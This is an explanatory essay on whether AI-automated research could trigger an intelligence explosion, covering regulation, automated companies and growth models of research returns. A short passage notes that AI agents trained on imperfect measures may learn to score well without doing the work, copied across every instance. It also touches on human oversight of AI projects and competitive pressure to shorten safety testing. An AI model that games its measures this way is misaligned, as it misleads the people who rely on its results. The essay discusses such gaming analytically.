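Some activities need an official's permission. The investor Marc Andreessen, quoted in The Gradient, claims that AI is already illegal for most of the economy. Regulators take time partly because they are waiting for evidence, and AI could shorten that wait, for example with simulations good enough to replace some tests. The rest of the delay comes from deciding which risks the public should bear, and someone must still make that decision even with better evidence. AI also helps people who oppose a project. With GPT-4,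 a model from 2023, a homeowner could produce a 1,000-word objection to a planning application in five minutes, and someone then had to answer it.

Better AI should do more to lower the barrier posed by liability, because liability penalizes mistakes and better AI makes fewer of them. Narayanan and Kapoor's guide cites a survey in which most American doctors used AI, for tasks such as transcribing notes, but only about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024. They credit malpractice law and professional codes, among other things, with keeping doctors careful. If an AI system clearly made fewer errors than doctors, the same laws would give doctors a reason to use it. However, showing that serious errors are rare requires a great many patients, which greater intelligence cannot supply.

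Vested interests are harder to shift, because the people who object may fully understand the change. A train driver who opposes driverless trains is probably right about what they would do to the job. Faster growth elsewhere could pay for generous compensation, which works if the losers trust the offer and can't take more by force. Competitors can sometimes bypass vested interests instead. Big Think's report on a 2025 conference about technological progress recounts the economist Samuel Hammond's example of Uber. City taxi commissions could have adopted ride-hailing but did not, and Uber grew without them until taxis hardly mattered in many parts of the United States.

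Organisational habit is also weakest where there are competitors. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Trilemma* (2026), the writer Sebastian Mallaby expects "enormous internal politics" inside any institution that adopts AI. A new company can avoid much of this by organising itself around AI from the start. The aircraft company Boom Supersonic did something similar in manufacturing when it faced a wait of months for a part that would have passed through half a dozen plants. It made the part in one plant of its own within days. Nobody can bypass air traffic control in this way, because it has no competitors, and it still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology.

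In other cases the obstacle is a lack of demand for more of what AI produces. In the 1970s, the contract for a multimillion-dollar deal might run to only 15 pages, because retyping was tedious. AI lets lawyers cover a thousand unlikely situations and then argue about them for weeks, which adds work without obviously adding value. But low use does not always mean low demand. Nearly a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer than 1% of users ran one on any given day. Use rose dramatically once ChatGPT began to choose the model automatically.

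The strongest obstacles arise where a public body has no competitor and powerful people lose from the change. A city water system has both problems, so it is unusually hard to generalise from.

### AI research as an exception

Hardly any of these obstacles apply to AI research itself, which needs few permissions from outside the company. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, published by the Foundation for American Innovation in February 2026, predicted that automation would expand the effective workforce of each leading American AI company from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two. Fukuyama's argument is compatible with this prediction, since he accepts that software scales much more easily than manufactured products.

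Narayanan and Kapoor answer that building powerful AI also depends on things outside the company that better technical design cannot provide. Much useful knowledge is a trade secret or exists only in people's working habits. Learning more about drugs or economic policy requires experiments on people, which societies restrict. This is a good reply about an AI meant to run a hospital, but a weaker one about AI research, where many experiments need only the company's own chips.

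In a 2026 note on Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI now does, Narayanan gives a different reply, which concerns the research itself. He argues that a company can delegate tasks to AI without fully automating them, automate every task without automating the whole process, and automate the process without speeding up progress. Nor does faster progress have to become an intelligence explosion. He cites software as a precedent, because AI now writes practically all the code at many companies, yet they release software only moderately faster and the benefit to users remains unclear. He expects people to keep doing the essential but hard-to-specify work that falls between tasks, so a human bottleneck would remain.

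The precedent covers only about a year, and the work between tasks may shrink as agents take on longer projects. Narayanan accepts that agents may soon overcome their present weakness at open-ended research, and his argument does not depend on that weakness.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit in their guide that they are more likely to be wrong if recursive self-improvement arrives. Narayanan thinks the human bottleneck is worth keeping because it leaves people in control. He proposes that governments regulate research loops that run without people. Such regulation would be necessary only if companies could otherwise remove people from the loops. In that case, the limit on AI research would come from a political decision and would last only as long as governments enforced it.

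## The view that automated researchers will organise themselves

Companies can take people out of research loops only if something else does the organising. On a third view, AI systems will do this easily, because people cause most of what slows organisations down. They take years to train, forget things, sleep, quarrel and leave for better pay. A company staffed by AI systems would have few of these problems, so it could grow and reorganise faster than any company has before.

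Patel made this case in a 2025 essay about fully automated companies, in which AIs fill every job, including management. In a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The wisdom of Dwarkesh* (2025), he complains that most people think only about how clever a single AI will be. He believes the bigger advantages are collective and arise because AIs are digital, so a company can copy, distil, merge, scale and evolve them. (Distilling a model means training another, usually smaller and cheaper, to imitate it.) He therefore agrees with Evans and colleagues that organisation matters a great deal, but expects AIs to be much better at organising themselves than people are.

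### Workers that a company can copy

A company can add another excellent AI engineer by copying a file, whereas hiring a human one means finding the person, outbidding competitors and waiting months while they learn how the company works. Running a copy of the best AI worker also takes no more chips than running a copy of an average one built on the same model. Patel imagines Google with a million copies of its best software engineers.

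Copies can also share what they find without teaching one another. A human researcher may spend six months on an idea that fails and write little of it down, so a colleague may later repeat the failure. An AI agent can leave a complete log, and another agent can start from that log or from the first agent's whole context (the text it was working from).

Facts pass between agents in this way more easily than skills do. Today's models learn mostly during training, so what an agent picks up on a task stays in its notes unless the developer trains the model again. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says he has argued for a year and a half that models are less productive because they lack some learning abilities. For now, a company can copy its AI workers' training but not much of their experience. If developers fix this, a month of practice by one copy could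 benefit all the others.

Patel estimates that an automated researcher would do about fifty times as much work in a week as a human one because of its speed. If the AI works ten times as fast and never stops, it does 42 times as much, since a week has 168 hours, or 4.2 times a 40-hour working week. To reach fifty, the AI would have to work about twelve times as fast, or the human would have to work only 34 hours a week. If the human works 60 hours a week, as some people at AI companies do, an AI that is ten times as fast does 28 times as much.

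The calculation counts only work that does not have to wait for anything. Suppose a researcher spends a 40-hour week preparing an experiment that runs on the company's chips for another five days, so the project takes twelve days in all. The AI does the preparation in four hours, but the experiment still takes five days, so the project goes only about 2.3 times as fast. The AI can prepare other experiments in the meantime, but those need chips too.

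AI workers also have no careers, draw no salary and cannot resign. Human researchers compete for credit, keep promising ideas to themselves and sometimes take them to a competitor. But the AI workers' advantage applies only within one company, since rival companies would still keep secrets from one another.

Management might change the most. A human manager can closely follow the work of perhaps ten people, so a large company needs several layers of managers, and information gets lost at every layer. In Patel's essay, copies of Google's chief executive replace the company's middle managers. The copy that reviews a minor code change has the same aims and general knowledge as the copy that sets the company's strategy, and neither has a department's interests to protect.

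A company could run two versions of an automated research team on the same problems, keep the better one and copy it exactly. It cannot do this with a successful human department, which depends on particular people and their habits. But the company has to find out which automated team is better, and that is slow when it takes a year to learn whether a research direction is worthwhile.

### Shared errors and the cost of keeping up

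Managers that are copies of the same model rarely misunderstand each other, but they also rarely catch each other's mistakes. Suppose each reviewer misses one fault in ten. Three reviewers with independent errors would all miss only one fault in a thousand, while three copies with the same blind spots would still miss one in ten. A company can use different models as reviewers, or train some copies to be critical, but it then loses some of the shared understanding that made copies attractive as managers.

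Sharing everything also takes more computing power as the workforce grows. If a thousand agents each write one page an hour and read everyone else's, together they read about a million pages an hour. Ten times as many agents would read a hundred times as much, using chips that could have been running experiments. A large workforce therefore needs summaries, specialists and some kind of hierarchy, and Farrell and Shalizi point out that summaries lose information. According to Noahpinion, the writer Ramez Naam argues that swarms of agents are less effective than many people believe.

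Incentive problems can also remain when researchers have no careers to advance. Employers have long had trouble with staff who know more than they do and have aims of their own. An AI agent's aims come from its training, which rewards whatever the developer managed to measure. If the measure is slightly wrong, agents may learn to score well without doing the work, and every copy will have the same flaw. Fixing the flaw is easier in one respect than dealing with dishonest staff one by one, because the developer can retrain all the copies together, but only after someone notices it.

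Patel could still be right despite these problems, because human companies also have shared blind spots, spend too long in meetings and reward the wrong things, yet they still invent. The problems would slow an intelligence explosion substantially only if the losses they cause grew almost as fast as the workforce's output.

### Chimpanzees and civilisation

The collective advantages Patel describes would apply even to AIs no cleverer than people, but Yudkowsky has long argued that better minds would matter more. The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated about six or seven million years ago, a short time in evolution. Human brains are about three times as large as chimpanzee brains but have the same main parts. This fairly small change in design made the difference between using sticks to catch termites and landing on the moon. If a similar change to an AI's design had a similar effect,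 we could infer little about the result from how human organisations work.

Researchers who study cultural evolution read the same history differently. Our species is about 300,000 years old, and for nearly all of that time people lived by hunting and gathering, with brains much like ours. On this account, the change in the brain made people good enough at learning from one another that knowledge began to accumulate, which eventually led to farming, cities and spacecraft. The large gap between humans and chimpanzees would come from crossing that threshold, which a species can do only once. AI systems trained on human writing have already crossed it when they start.

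This reply weakens the inference from slightly better brains to vastly better technology, but Patel could also use it to support his view. If the decisive step was a better way to pass on knowledge, then machines that can share their full records, and perhaps one day their skills, might cross a second threshold. The chimpanzee comparison cannot show whether a second threshold exists, but it does show that a small change in design can have enormous effects when it allows a new way to accumulate knowledge.

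### AI research as a problem with checkable answers

Until the autumn of 2026, Patel expected superintelligence to take most of a decade. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) now expects it by 2030 and thinks that AIs as good as the best human AI researchers are at most a couple of years away. He changed his mind mostly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2025 they won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and a year later they solved the Navier–Stokes problem.

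Ord objects that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or open up new fields of mathematics. Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without that ability. He adds that the ability matters less in AI research than in mathematics, because mathematicians want to understand why something is true, whereas an AI company mainly wants to know whether a change makes training cheaper or the model smarter. Trying thousands of dull ideas is therefore more useful to the company than to a mathematician.

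His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Google researchers published in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, because the main components already existed. A tireless system that knew the whole literature might have combined them sooner.

One problem with this example is that some algorithms help only at large scale. James Tillman and Tom Davidson of the research organisation Forethought discuss such algorithms, including the transformer, in its podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026). An automated researcher testing thousands of ideas on a few chips each might have tried the transformer, seen little benefit and moved on. Better judgement about which small-scale results will hold up in large models would help, but that is close to the skill that Ord finds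 missing.

Another objection, from Cindy Wu on X, is that much of the work in AI research is defining a measure that models cannot game. Patel answers that good measures already exist. Developers can check how well a model predicts text it has never seen, or how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game. He also notes that improvements tend to carry over to other tasks. Researchers built the transformer for translation, for example, and it also turned out to be good at generating images. His answer is persuasive about broad learning ability but less so about skills for which nobody has a good test. Patel remarks that a model able to solve a Millennium Prize problem still can't do his video editing.

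Data might also run short. The news outlet Transformer, in *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, describes how AI can generate mathematics problems, keep the ones with verified answers and train on them. Answers in other fields are harder to check, so the data may have to come from human experts or from real use. Patel paid for a study of public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. This gives the sceptics limited support, because most of the gains came from filtering text and generating artificial text, which AI researchers do without expertise in other fields. The study covers the first stage of training, in which models learn to predict text, so it is weaker evidence about teaching them jobs that hardly anyone has written down.

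### A software intelligence explosion inside one company

Davidson's case for a software intelligence explosion relies on the idea that better algorithms work like extra researchers. If a company's AI researchers find an algorithm that halves the computing power each of them needs, the company can run twice as many on its existing chips, and the larger workforce looks for the next improvement. Forethought describes such an explosion as faster and harder to govern than one that needs new chips and factories.

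The loop speeds up only if each improvement adds more to research than it takes to find the next one. Davidson and Tom Houlden, who have worked out this argument most fully, guessed in 2025 that a software intelligence explosion had about a 60% chance of fitting more than three years of AI progress into less than one. They thought more than ten years of progress in that time was unlikely, giving it about a 20% chance.

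How far the loop could go is even less certain. One estimate extrapolates from Chinchilla scaling, a formula that relates a language model's performance to its size and the amount of training data. The estimate implies that an ideal brain would be as small as a honeybee's and would learn for a million years. Tillman doubts this estimate, and it does apply a formula fitted to ordinary language models to a case unlike any of them. Forethought notes that AI companies hold the data needed to settle such questions, and argues for publishing it.

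### A century of progress in a decade

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) extend Davidson's argument about how fast AI improves AI to the rest of technology. They argue that AI able to stand in for human researchers could produce a century of technological progress in a decade or less. They base this on an estimate that, even if AI improved at half its recent rate, AI research effort could overtake that of all human researchers and then grow another millionfold within ten years.

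A millionfold increase in ten years means that effort quadruples every year. Progress would grow by less than effort, but still by a lot. In the research equation, with λ at 0.5, a million times the effort produces a thousand times the progress, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. Making a century of progress in a decade requires only ten times the progress. The weak point of the argument is that a million times as many chemists would not make progress much faster if they had to share today's laboratories and wait for the same trials.

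MacAskill and Moorhouse still treat institutions as important. They worry that new weapons, AI-enabled autocracies and disputes over the rights of digital beings would arrive in quick succession, and that some decisions would come too early, or matter too much, to be left to later AI systems. Countries took 23 years after the first atomic bomb to agree on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. If events had moved ten times as fast, they would have had about two years and four months.

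### The AI Futures Project's forecast

The most specific recent forecast comes from the AI Futures Project, which published the scenario *AI 2027* in 2025. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, it will have arrived when a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually every task before 2028.

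Lifland and colleagues' biggest piece of evidence is an estimate by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI, that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as before, mostly because of its own AI. They calculate that AI by itself is speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Three months earlier, even using their most aggressive model, they had put the chance of such a speed-up by November below 4%. They then estimated the arrival date in several ways.

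| Method | Superhuman AI researcher arrives |
|---|---|
| Their full model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |
| Extending the recent rise in AI's research taste, its skill at choosing what to try | July or September 2027 |
| Extending the growth in AI's boost to software research as models improve | July or December 2027 |
| Extending Anthropic's figures on how much of its research it has automated | Late 2027 |
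| Extending staff's own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work | Mid-2028 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the methods share much of their data. Several rely on Anthropic's data or on what its staff report about themselves, and Lifland and colleagues warn that such reports may be too optimistic. But some of the simple methods leave out the further speed-up that more automation would bring, so they are too cautious if the loop is strong.

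The forecast is most sensitive to METR's estimate of the overall speed-up, and METR would not be surprised by a true value anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. At the bottom of that range, AI's own contribution would be only about 1.2 times, which would fit the group's older and slower forecasts much better. The group's full model also predicts a later arrival if AI had already sped progress up by 1.2 times in May, because the recent rise is then less steep. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the new evidence moved Eli Lifland's median from about 2030 to 2027, and a revised estimate could move it back just as far.

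Other people who have followed the same evidence are more cautious. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate introduced by Patel (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project put the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AIs better than any human expert before 2029 above 50%. The AI researcher Ege Erdil put it at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

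Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google shows AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than benchmarks suggest. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the *AI 2027* scenario implied. This counts against forecasts based on task length. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) of the AI Futures Project had already criticised that method in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, conceding that nobody knows what length of task would correspond to a fully automated programmer. Naam's data challenges the November forecast less directly, but it gives reason to doubt that good results on tidy tasks will carry over to the rest of research.

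### The company around the AI

Lifland and colleagues forecast what will happen if nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI down. They want such a slowdown, because they think companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. The condition matters for the idea that automated researchers will organise themselves, because even if the agents divide the work and check the results, people still own the chips, decide what the agents may do and can stop the project.

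Anthropic has set itself one such limit. Rodriguez explains in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the company has defined a point at which its AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. Before reaching that point, Anthropic plans to make its models harder to steal and to monitor everything that happens in its AI development. In August 2026 it said it had not reached this point.

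A company can weaken a rule it has made for itself, and competition gives it an incentive to. Automated researchers strengthen that incentive because, by Amdahl's law, a fixed safety check takes up a larger share of each development cycle as the rest gets faster. A company that tests each model for a month before letting it build the next can produce at most twelve generations a year, however well its agents organise themselves, while a competitor that tests for a week can produce up to fifty-two.

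## The view that coordination is one measurable factor among several

A month of safety testing or a badly organised team of agents would slow AI research by an amount that depends on how fast the rest of the research process is improving. Economists who study growth therefore model how research input, existing knowledge and the losses from working in parallel combine, and try to estimate each from data. On this view, coordination could decide whether an intelligence explosion happens, but so could a shortage of chips or the growing difficulty of finding new ideas, and researchers can only learn which matters most by measuring them.

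### The condition for an explosion

Let A in the research equation stand for the quality of AI algorithms, measured by how much AI work a company gets from each chip. If AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips, research input grows in step with A. The input term (with exponent λ) and the knowledge term (with exponent φ) then combine into one:

yearly improvement in A is proportional to A^(λ + φ)

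If λ + φ equals 1, an AI that is twice as good improves by twice as much each year, so its percentage growth rate stays constant. If the sum is above 1, the growth rate rises as A rises, even without any new chips or people. If the sum is below 1, the growth rate falls as A rises.

If λ = 0.9 and φ = 0.3, their sum is 1.2 and each doubling of A takes 13% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a year, ten doublings (roughly a thousandfold improvement) take 5.8 years, and A reaches infinity in the equation before the end of the eighth year. If the agents coordinate worse, repeating one another's experiments and losing track of results, so that λ is only 0.6, the sum is 0.9. Each doubling then takes 7% longer than the last, and there is no explosion. The thousandfold improvement still happens, but it takes about fourteen years.

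Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to become infinite. In the example, the twenty-first doubling would have to take about 23 days, which is impossible if it requires a training run that lasts months. The infinity also results partly from the choice of equation. When yearly improvement is a power of A, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord shows that if the improvement were proportional to A × log A instead, progress would accelerate forever without ever reaching infinity.

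He adds that this kind of model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, since A measures how efficiently AI does research, not how intelligent it is. A company could also use the research to make its AI more intelligent, so the model may understate what is possible. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that the argument doesn't need a sudden leap in what AI can do, because a long series of small improvements is enough if each one makes the next possible.

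Economists can test the condition without measuring λ and φ separately. As long as φ is below 1, λ + φ > 1 is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) > 1. When algorithms and research input have both grown at steady rates, this ratio equals the growth rate of the algorithms divided by that of the input. In the two examples above, the ratio is 1.29 and 0.86.

Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI collects published estimates of the ratio in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*. The estimates are 0.83 for computer chess, 1.2 and 1.26 in two studies of computer vision, and 1.89 for language models. The ranges for chess and vision include 1, so they are compatible with either outcome. The range for language models starts just above 1.

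These estimates measure λ for human teams, which grew from dozens of people to thousands. A workforce of ten million agents could run into problems that no human team was large enough to have.

### A ceiling on useful researchers

The standard equation allows for waste when many researchers work at once, but sets no limit on how fast they can make progress. Trammell finds the lack of a limit implausible. He imagines engineers trying to double the productivity of a robot factory. No number of today's engineers could do it in ten minutes, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. An accurate simulator of the production line would let engineers test many changes at once. This is an example of parallelisation technology, his term for tools and methods that raise the number of researchers who can usefully work at the same time.

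In Trammell's model, the usable research input is either the raw input or the amount that parallelisation technology can absorb, whichever is smaller. A company with ten million agents and the means to coordinate one million gets the work of one million. What happens after AI takes over research then depends on how fast parallelisation technology improves:

- If it improves at least as fast as research input, the standard result holds.
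- If it improves more slowly than research input but faster than the technology under study, there is still an explosion, but a slower one.
- If it improves only fast enough to sustain ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate, but growth does not keep accelerating.

The table illustrates these cases with a simplified version of Trammell's more general model. The numbers are illustrative and do not come from Trammell. In this version, the input a company can absorb grows as A^p. If p is below 1, absorbable input eventually falls behind raw input and limits the pace of progress, so the exponent on A becomes pλ + φ. The table keeps φ at 0.3 and assumes that the first doubling of A takes a year. Its last row repeats the earlier example of poor coordination.

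| λ | p | Exponent on A | Each doubling of A | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 1.2 | 13% quicker than the last | 5.8 years |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 7% quicker | 7.3 years |
| 0.9 | about 0.78 | 1 | Equally quick | 10 years |
| 0.6 | 1 | 0.9 | 7% slower | 13.9 years |

The second row shows an explosion and the third does not, but they reach a thousandfold improvement less than three years apart. Up to that point, the length of the first doubling matters at least as much as whether the growth counts as an explosion. If the first doubling took three months instead of a year, even the last row would reach a thousandfold improvement in three and a half years.

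Trammell gives two reasons why AI research cannot be perfectly parallel. First, training runs and experiments contain calculations that have to wait for earlier ones, so extra chips allow more experiments but do not shorten any of them. This delay has nothing to do with organisation, and only technical advances such as faster chips can reduce it. Second, a very large number of researchers is difficult to coordinate.

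He expects automated researchers to be much easier to coordinate than people, which could raise the ceiling a lot when AI takes over. After that, raising it further is an ordinary research problem. To illustrate the problem of shared blind spots, he suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. But he thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

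History provides little evidence about the point at which adding researchers stops helping. Trammell believes parallelisation technology has usually kept up with the supply of researchers, and if so, past research seldom reached that point. He proposes giving larger and larger teams of agents the same problem and the same amount of time, and recording the team size at which additional agents stop helping. Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind, likewise treats coordination among agents as an ability separate from skill at individual tasks, and notes that most benchmarks do not measure it.

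### Weak links

Trammell's ceiling applies even if AI does all the research. If people still do some of it, the part they do creates a second ceiling. Economists study this second ceiling with weak-link models, which divide research, or a whole economy, into tasks that must all be done. In 2017, Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones used such a model to work out when automation could make economic growth explosive. They emphasised full automation because, as Baumol had pointed out, the slowest part can limit the whole.

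Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) applies this approach to individual fields of research. How much AI speeds up a field depends on the share of tasks it performs, how productive it is at them and how strong the bottlenecks are. The same AI could therefore speed up software design far more than cancer research.

The strength of the bottlenecks depends on how well more of one kind of work can make up for a shortage of another. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). At σ = 0, more of one kind does not help at all, just as extra wheels do not help a car factory that is short of engines. At higher values it helps somewhat. For example, more careful analysis of old experiments may reduce the need for new ones.

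Tadepalli derives the most research that a company could do if it had unlimited AI labour for the tasks AI can perform. With L human researchers and a share α (alpha) of tasks automated, the limit is

L / (1 − α)^(1/(1 − σ))

Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks. At σ = 0, research capacity tops out at ten times the human level, the same limit as under Amdahl's law, because the human researchers all move to the remaining tenth of the tasks and can give each one ten times as much attention. At σ = 0.2, the abundant AI work makes up for a little of the shortage in those remaining tasks, which raises the limit to about 18 times. At σ = 0.5 it is 100 times, and at Tadepalli's preferred value of 0.61 it is roughly 370. A fairly small disagreement about σ, such as 0.2 versus 0.61, therefore changes the limit about twentyfold. Progress speeds up by less than capacity grows, because of losses from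 parallel work. If λ is 0.6, a hundredfold increase in capacity makes progress about sixteen times as fast.

The kind of task left in the human share also matters. Some tasks, such as choosing which research directions are worth a year's work, remain there because AI is not yet good enough, and a better model may take them over. Others remain for institutional reasons. Hindustan Times' *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* gives the example of negotiating to acquire a collection of undigitised scientific papers, which requires the owner's agreement. Signing a contract for electricity, answering to a regulator and approving the release of a model are similar. People may keep such tasks even if an AI could do them well, because the law, the company or the other party requires a person to be responsible. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and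 colleagues, 2026) allows for this by distinguishing research that AI could do from research that it actually does.

Suppose that institutional tasks make up 2% of research work, that this share never shrinks and that AI takes over everything else. Research capacity could then rise to at most about 130 times the human level if σ is 0.2, or 2,500 times if σ is 0.5. Either limit would eventually end an explosion, but only after an enormous acceleration. A company could also shrink the 2%, for instance if a manager approved a programme of a thousand experiments instead of each experiment separately.

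### Two conditions and a 49% result

In Tadepalli's model, the human share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, so the limit keeps rising. An explosion requires the limit to rise fast enough and the supply of AI labour to grow fast enough to make use of it. Tadepalli defines AI's capability as the share of research tasks it can perform, and its efficiency as the work it does per chip on those tasks.

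Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability because the standard equation lets quantity replace quality without limit. It implies that some number of first-year computer science students could do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. In Tadepalli's model, if efficiency alone improves, the tasks that only people can do limit overall progress. If capability alone improves, the company has to spread the same amount of AI labour over more tasks. Whether progress accelerates depends on which of the two improves more slowly.

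Tadepalli measures efficiency mainly by how much less computing power a model needs to reach the same score on a test. He estimates that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year, while the research staff of leading AI companies has grown about 2.4-fold. Each doubling of research input has therefore brought about 1.07 doublings of efficiency, just above the 1 needed for an intelligence explosion.

He measures capability by METR's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) that a model completes in half of its attempts. It has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. He calculates from the lengths of 96 METR tasks that each doubling lets AI take over about 60% of the work still left to people. After removing the part of the trend that came from larger training runs, he gets a capability return of 3.45, again compared with a threshold of 1.

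All of these inputs are uncertain, so Tadepalli ran 200,000 simulations with values drawn from plausible ranges. An explosion occurred in 49% of them. The capability condition held in 85% and the efficiency condition in 56%. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, compared with 24% for all the other inputs together. No explosion occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, while 85% of the fifth with the fastest progress produced one. Published estimates of this rate range from about 9% a year to more than threefold a year. Tadepalli warns that the 49% is not a probability, because it depends on the ranges he chose to span the published evidence.

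Coordination enters this model through λ, which multiplies both returns. If λ were 7% lower for AI agents than for the human teams in the data, the efficiency return would fall from 1.07 to just under 1, and the model would no longer produce an explosion. If λ were 10% higher, the return would be about 1.18. Coordination has this much influence only because the other estimates put the return so close to the threshold of 1. If the language-model estimate of 1.89 is right, λ would have to fall by almost half to bring the return down to 1.

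The capability estimate has more room for error, but it assumes that AI progresses on real research much as it does on METR's tasks. The gap that Naam found between benchmarks and real work matters less here because Tadepalli's formula uses how fast the time horizon grows, not how long it is. With his other inputs unchanged, the capability condition would fail only if the time horizon for real research took more than about fifteen months to double.

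### Whether better thinking can replace more experiments

Tadepalli's model includes only the chips that run AI researchers, but researchers also need chips for experiments. If a company gets a hundred times as many researchers but no more chips for experiments, the gain depends on how far careful thought can substitute for experiments.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure how well computing power can replace researchers, using the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over those years computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If companies reacted by buying far more computing power per researcher, that suggests one can replace the other. Whitfill and Wu estimated an elasticity of substitution of 2.58, which means the two are good substitutes.

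The second version changes one assumption, so that researchers need experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, not just computing power in general. The largest models grew so quickly that each such experiment became more expensive even as computing power became cheaper. The estimated elasticity fell to −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

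The condition for an explosion depends on the version used. It is λ + φ > 1 if the elasticity is above 1, and φ > 1 if the elasticity is below 1. If φ exceeds 1, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without AI, which Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

Neither version is clearly better, and 27 observations from four companies are too few to decide between them. The first uses more reliable data, but if it were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed its estimate. The second depends heavily on a guess that every company, in every year, spent a third as much computing power on research as on training. Whitfill and Wu took this ratio from one press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing power in 2024 and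 final training runs used 10%.

If extra researchers do need extra experiments, more chips would help a company much more than better internal coordination. The company would then depend on investors, chip factories and local politics. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

### How strong the loop is now

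Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid these difficulties by measuring the whole loop. They ask how much a gain in AI's ability speeds up research, and how much the faster research then adds to that ability. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many benchmarks. One point on the index is roughly the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8.

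By their estimates, a doubling of research effort has come with about one doubling of algorithmic efficiency, and a doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must raise research productivity by about 15%.

The actual figure seems to be about 9%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI's benefit to engineers was still in doubt. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point. Reaching the threshold would require roughly a tenfold gain over the same 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate.

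But an average over 16 points doesn't show whether the rate has risen recently, and they believe the effect has been growing. If the last doubling of productivity had come with the last four points, for example, the current rate would be nearly 19% a point, well above the threshold. So even if they are right that the loop was not yet self-sustaining in September 2026, it could become self-sustaining soon afterwards.

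METR's later estimate that Anthropic is improving its AI about twice as fast as before does not contradict them. Noahpinion reports that METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause, but Anthropic was still adding chips and staff. A self-sustaining loop would have to keep accelerating even if that growth stopped.

Naam is much more sceptical. He calculates that the loop now has roughly 10–20% of the strength it needs to sustain itself, whereas the figures from Cunningham and colleagues imply about 60%. His reasons are that each gain in AI's ability produces a smaller speed-up in research, and that further acceleration will take exponentially more computing power and money. He expects AI to become superhuman in fields such as formal mathematics, where machines can check their own answers, but doubts that this will carry over to everything else. He also concedes that forecasters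 have repeatedly underestimated AI and that he could be doing the same.

The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas also consider an explosion less likely. In Noahpinion's summary, they find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it requires more research spending than the last. They also estimate a model of recursive self-improvement and conclude that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find.

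That finding alone does not rule out an explosion. In the example with λ = 0.9 and φ = 0.3, ideas get harder to find, in that the same effort produces a smaller percentage gain each time. Progress still explodes because better AI adds research effort faster than the difficulty rises. The outcome depends on how quickly ideas get harder to find and whether the extra agents can work together well enough to compensate.

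Evidence about research taste, by contrast, makes an explosion look more likely. *TasteVal* (2026) compares AI systems with human experts at choosing experiments, and estimates that AI's taste doubles with every 4.6 points on the Epoch index. The AI Futures Project had assumed about 8 points in one version of its forecasting model. With the faster rate, better taste alone produces an explosion in 88% of the model's simulations, up from 51%. This result assumes that AI has already taken over all coding and that the parts of taste *TasteVal* did not measure follow a similar trend.

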